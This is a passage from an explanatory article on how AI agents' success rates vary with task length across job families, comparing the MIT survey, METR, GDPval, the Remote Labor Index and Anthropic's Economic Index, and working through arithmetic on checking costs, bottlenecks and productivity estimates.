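This gives a success rate of 63% on one-hour tasks and 55% on 16-hour tasks. On METR's suite, the success rate of a model with a four-hour horizon and a typical slope would fall from 77% to 23% over the same range.

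When the curve is this flat, a time horizon is almost meaningless. The formula gives a 50% success rate for tasks of about 100 hours, near the longest in the data, and 80% for tasks of about three seconds, far shorter than any in the data. Near a 60% success rate, a gain of two percentage points doubles the length of task the models can do at that rate, while on METR's curves a doubling takes about 15 points. Mertens and colleagues report that feasible task length doubled every 2.7 months, but they prefer to measure progress by the success rate. The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

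The researchers describe this as a rising tide, in which AI improves on tasks of every length at once. The alternative is a crashing wave, in which models quickly go from failing to succeeding on tasks of a given length. If progress continued at the same rate, models would succeed at 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, at the minimum standard. The researchers call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

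### Differences between job families

The survey has separate results for 22 job families. The slope in the table is the change in the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), when a task takes ten times as long.

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Slope (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours | −0.34 (0.08) |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 (0.06) |
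| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 (0.06) |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 (0.06) |
| Education and library | 61.0% | 7.5 hours | −0.15 (0.06) |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 (0.07) |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −0.06 (0.07) |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 (0.20) |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | 0.06 (0.19) |

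Repair work has the highest success rate of all 22 families, at 69%, but only because the survey leaves out the repairs themselves and covers tasks such as writing instructions and reports. The data on legal work are too few to show whether task length matters. Plausible slopes range from about −0.3 to 0.5, so the true slope could be as steep as in computing.

Mertens and colleagues suggest why families may differ. Suppose the number of steps in a task of length T is proportional to T^γ, and every step has to go right. If the number of steps a model can manage before a fatal mistake varies with spread σ, the curve's slope is −γ/σ. A family has a flat curve if its longer tasks add few dependent steps. For example, a lawyer who reads 300 pages instead of 30 needs ten times as long, but may not have to make any more decisions.

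The formula also gives a flat curve if γ is large and σ is even larger. In that case, tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty that length predicts little. The survey can't separate these two explanations, just as METR's data can't separate a falling failure rate from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

The slopes differ much more between the survey and METR's results than between job families. Mertens and colleagues calculate a slope of −1.08 from METR's data, four times as steep as their own, and for individual models on METR's suite it is about −2. They think this may be mainly because METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, such as finding a bug. But their own slope for computer and mathematical work is only −0.29, so the field of work can't be the main reason.

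The format of the tasks probably matters more. A person who says a task takes 20 hours may be counting time spent collecting information, which the survey's prompt provides from the start. In that case, the model does only the last part of the work. In METR's tasks, the agent has to open the files, run the code and deal with its earlier mistakes. Errors in the workers' time estimates also flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap.

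### What Claude's users bring to it

The Anthropic Economic Index uses records of real requests. For the January report, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from its Claude.ai app and a million exchanges from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples come from November 2025. Claude matched each record to an O*NET task, estimated how long a person would need without AI, and judged whether the request had succeeded.

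Success was 67% in the app and 49% on the API. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more, crossing 50% at 3.5 hours. In the app, success fell more slowly, and the trend line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. In a summary of the report, Anthropic (2026) says most of the data come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of two hours on METR's tasks.

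Users of the app can correct Claude as it works and break a long task into pieces, so the 19 hours measure what a person and a model achieve together. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to manage. As with OpenAI's figures, users may bring harder tasks as the model improves, and an AI model decides what counts as a success.

Anthropic also used these data to estimate "effective AI coverage" for whole occupations, which is the share of a worker's day that Claude could do successfully. The estimate combines success rates from the app, hours per task from earlier estimates by Claude, and task frequencies from O*NET's surveys of workers.

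Weighting by hours changes which occupations look most affected. People have used Claude for only two of data entry keyers' nine tasks, but one of those two fills most of the day, so the occupation has one of the highest coverage scores. Radiologists also move up, because interpreting images and writing reports take most of their time. Microbiologists move down, because the half of their tasks that Claude covers doesn't include the laboratory work that takes the most hours.

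A task can be covered without AI having taken it over. For example, Anthropic can't tell from a conversation about a lecture whether the teacher then spends less time lecturing.

### Why the answers differ so much

| Test | Typical human time | What the AI gets | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 5 hours (median) | Full request and files | Experts rate it at least as good as a professional's work | 47.6% (best model) |
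| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours (median) | Client's brief and files | A reasonable client would accept the whole project | 2.5% (best agent) |
| MIT survey | 2.75 hours (median) | 150 words with all the facts | A manager could use it without edits | 60% (all models) |
| Economic Index, API | 1.7 hours (mean) | A company's request | Claude judges that it succeeded | 49% |
| Economic Index, app | 3.1 hours (mean) | A conversation with a user | Claude judges that it succeeded | 67% |

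Task length explains only a small part of the range in success rates. The median project in the Remote Labor Index is 2.3 times as long as the median GDPval task. If success fell with task length at a rate typical of METR's suite, that difference would lower a 47.6% success rate on GDPval to about 31%, which is still 12 times the actual result on the Remote Labor Index.

The pass criterion has a large effect on the success rate. In the MIT survey, 60% of answers pass if they only have to be adequate, but 27% of the same answers pass if they have to be better than a person's. The Remote Labor Index is strict in another way, because a project with five good files and one broken file fails.

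The kind of work matters at least as much. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, whereas many freelance projects require 3D models, animation or sound. The projects that agents failed cost less per hour of human work, about $22 on average, than GDPval tasks, which are priced using median wages of about $42.

None of these percentages is the share of jobs that AI can do. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring whether an agent can replace a freelancer on a whole project. The Economic Index measures how useful Claude is to people who have already decided to use it. An employer who wants to know how many hours AI would save needs other numbers besides a success rate.

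### One job, three answers

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week, spending 30% of that time on short tasks, 40% on medium ones and 30% on long ones. An AI agent succeeds at 90% of the short tasks, 60% of the medium ones and 25% of the long ones. The analyst gives the agent every task, checks each result, and redoes the failures from scratch. Checking a result takes 20% of the time it would take the analyst to do the task.

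| Tasks | Hours a week | Success rate | Hours of successful work | Hours of checking | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12 | 90% | 10.8 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Medium | 16 | 60% | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Long | 12 | 25% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| All | 40 | 58.5% | 23.4 | 8.0 | 15.4 |

The hour-weighted success rate, the kind of figure effective AI coverage gives, is 58.5%. The analyst saves only 38.5% of the week, or 15.4 hours, because checking takes eight hours.

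Suppose the analyst's employer wants finished results with nobody checking along the way, and each result needs one short, one medium and one long task to succeed. If the three succeed independently, 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 13.5% of results succeed. If the agent's successes tend to occur on the same projects, the share could be higher, up to 25%, the success rate on the long tasks.

So the same agent, with the same success rates, can do 58.5% of the work, save 38.5% of the time or deliver 13.5% of the results. A headline about the share of a job that AI can do might refer to any of these figures.

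The saving follows a simple rule. If a task takes a person H hours, the agent succeeds with probability s, and checking takes a share c of H, then delegating it takes cH + (1 − s)H hours on average. The saving is

H − cH − (1 − s)H = (s − c)H

Ignoring what the AI costs, delegating a task saves time only if the AI's success rate exceeds the time spent checking its work, as a share of the time the task would take a person. The analyst's long tasks barely meet this condition. If checking them took 30% of the task time instead of 20%, the analyst would lose time by delegating them.

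GDPval provides measured values for the same calculation. Its tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, so the checking share was 27%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that a professional who tried it first and redid the failures would have worked at 0.87 times the normal speed. The speed would have been 1.02 times normal with o4-mini, which won 29.1%, and 1.12 times normal with GPT-5, which won 39%. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person when only the time taken to produce the work is counted.

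Calculating with the win rate probably understates the savings, because it assumes that people redo every losing product, including those that experts found acceptable. Even a poor product may need only a few edits. But the calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every failure. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing products catastrophic, or nearly 2% of all its work. If reviewers missed half of these, and each took 20 times as long to fix as the task itself takes, the fixes would add about 18% of the task's time on average, more than the 11% that GPT-5 saved.

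The same rule applies when the agent gets another attempt, but it is usually less likely to succeed after a failure because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

### Bottlenecks, and jobs that change shape

Economists make the point about finished results more generally. If a product requires several tasks that can't replace one another, the task that is hardest to speed up limits output. Even if AI did all of the analyst's short and medium tasks perfectly and no one had to check them, the long tasks would still take 12 hours. The analyst could therefore produce at most 3.3 times as much, however fast the AI became.

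This also affects which improvements matter most. Raising the success rate on long tasks from 25% to 50% would save the analyst three hours a week, compared with 1.2 hours for raising the rate on short tasks from 90% to 100%.

Anthropic's estimates of how much Claude speeds up tasks implied that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. Counting only the time saved on successful tasks lowered this to 1.2 points with data from the app and 1.0 with data from the API, according to Anthropic's summary. Also allowing for bottleneck tasks lowers it to between 0.6 and 0.8 points, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. These projections are for the models of late 2025, and the speed-ups behind them are Claude's own estimates.

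Checking can become the bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. These tools reduce the time spent checking, but they leave some of the output unread.

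The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that the tasks that make up a job can change. Mertens and colleagues expect many jobs to change so that AI does the tasks that suit it and people do the rest. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, treats each job as a set of tasks that AI may automate, assist with or leave unchanged, and adds new tasks that AI creates.

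Ten analysts like the one above work 400 hours a week and could save 154 of those hours. If the employer can move tasks between people, just over six analysts could do the work of ten, or ten could do 63% more, provided someone wants the extra output. Long tasks, including the time spent checking the agent's attempts at them, would also grow from 30% to 46% of the analysts' hours.

Whether the new job is better depends on which tasks remain. Anthropic examined how jobs would change without any of the tasks that people already use Claude for. Travel agents would lose the complex planning and keep the ticket purchases and payments, so their work would become less skilled. Property managers' work would become more skilled, because they would lose the bookkeeping and keep the contract negotiations. Wages could also rise or fall, depending on how much expertise the remaining tasks require.

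Reorganisation takes time, and it can't remove every bottleneck. A hospital can give a nurse's paperwork to an agent and assign the nurse more patients, but the agent can't do the bedside work. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest over the next few years and in jobs where the remaining tasks require someone to be physically present. It is weaker for digital work that a company can divide up in new ways.

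### What productivity and employment studies can attribute to AI

Studies of actual workplaces capture these adjustments, but most can't easily separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

The strongest design is an experiment that randomly assigns when people may use AI, so that any systematic difference in results comes from the AI. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers and found that models from early 2025 slowed them down. This is good evidence about those developers and tools. A model can therefore do well on software benchmarks and still slow its users down, as expected from the rule about checking shares.

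A follow-up with newer models suggested a speed-up, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to work without AI where they expected it to save time. The trial therefore lost the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. Many developers also ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. If four tasks run side by side for two hours, each takes two hours on the clock, but the developer has spent only two hours on all four.

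The evidence on output comes from a less controlled setting. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as agents spread through the company. By August 2026, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools.

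Following the same people rules out the possibility that the company hired more productive staff. It doesn't rule out that employees gained experience, that demand for Anthropic's products made sales easier, or that people adopt new tools when they have a lot to do. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software, as the maintainers' rejections of AI-written patches showed. Anthropic sells the tools, and few other companies have reorganised their work around AI so thoroughly.

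The same study reports that junior positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as the use of agents has grown, and that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement than on technical knowledge. The timing is consistent with agents doing work that beginners used to do, but the share can fall even if the company hires more juniors. If a company hires 30 juniors among 100 people one year and 40 among 200 the next, the junior share drops from 30% to 20%. A maturing company might also shift towards senior hires even without AI.

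To attribute a fall in young people's employment to AI, researchers need a comparison group, such as older colleagues in the same occupation or young people in jobs that AI hardly affects. Without one, they could mistake an ordinary hiring slump for an effect of AI, because slumps also tend to hit beginners first. It also helps to know how people use AI in each occupation. Anthropic notes that the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have used its distinction between automated and assisted work to study changes in the labour market.

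Surveys measure expectations. Anthropic asked 9,700 Claude users about their jobs, and those who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about their job security and pay, according to Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work*. Their optimism may be justified, but people who feel secure in their jobs may also be more willing to delegate, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

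### Where a time horizon is informative

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026), a review of research on agents that do digital work, describes two properties of work that help to sort job families. Persistence is the extent to which responsibility continues after the agent delivers something. Openness is how much the agent has to find out for itself because nobody specified it beforehand. METR's tasks are low on both. A horizon measured on them applies best to jobs that are also low on both, have many dependent steps, and produce results that are easy for people to check.

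Task-length measurements apply best to computer and mathematical occupations and to the digital parts of engineering and financial analysis. Much of this work produces a file that someone can test, and the MIT survey found that task length mattered more in computing and engineering than in most other job families. An employer still has to convert METR's hours into the hours its own experienced staff would need, then subtract review time. The result can be much lower, as the success rates inside OpenAI show.

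Office and administrative support tasks are mostly short, averaging 3.2 hours in the MIT survey. The longest horizons on METR's suite are already several times that, so another doubling would add little information. If an agent fails to process an office's invoices, the likely causes are unfamiliar software, missing information or an unusual case. A trial on a few hundred of the office's own invoices would be more useful than any horizon measurement.

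Legal and healthcare work also involve many documents, but a single error can do lasting harm. Someone therefore has to check nearly all of the agent's work, unless its mistakes are rare enough to accept. The relevant horizon is the one at a 98% or 99% success rate, which nobody has measured in any field. The MIT survey also did not establish that task length affects success in either job family.

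Managers, teachers and social workers have ongoing responsibilities. A manager can delegate a budget forecast to an AI agent, and the agent's time horizon may indicate how likely it is to get the forecast right. But the manager also has to notice when the forecast turns out to be wrong, persuade departments to spend less and deal with the results. The slope of −0.28 for management comes from written exercises that contained all the necessary facts, so it applies to the forecast and not to the work that follows.

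In construction, repair, food service and personal care, workers spend most of their hours on physical tasks. The success rates of 65–69% in these families apply only to text-based tasks. If a repair technician spends four hours of a 40-hour week on reports and orders, an agent that did all of them perfectly would save at most 10% of the week, whatever its time horizon.
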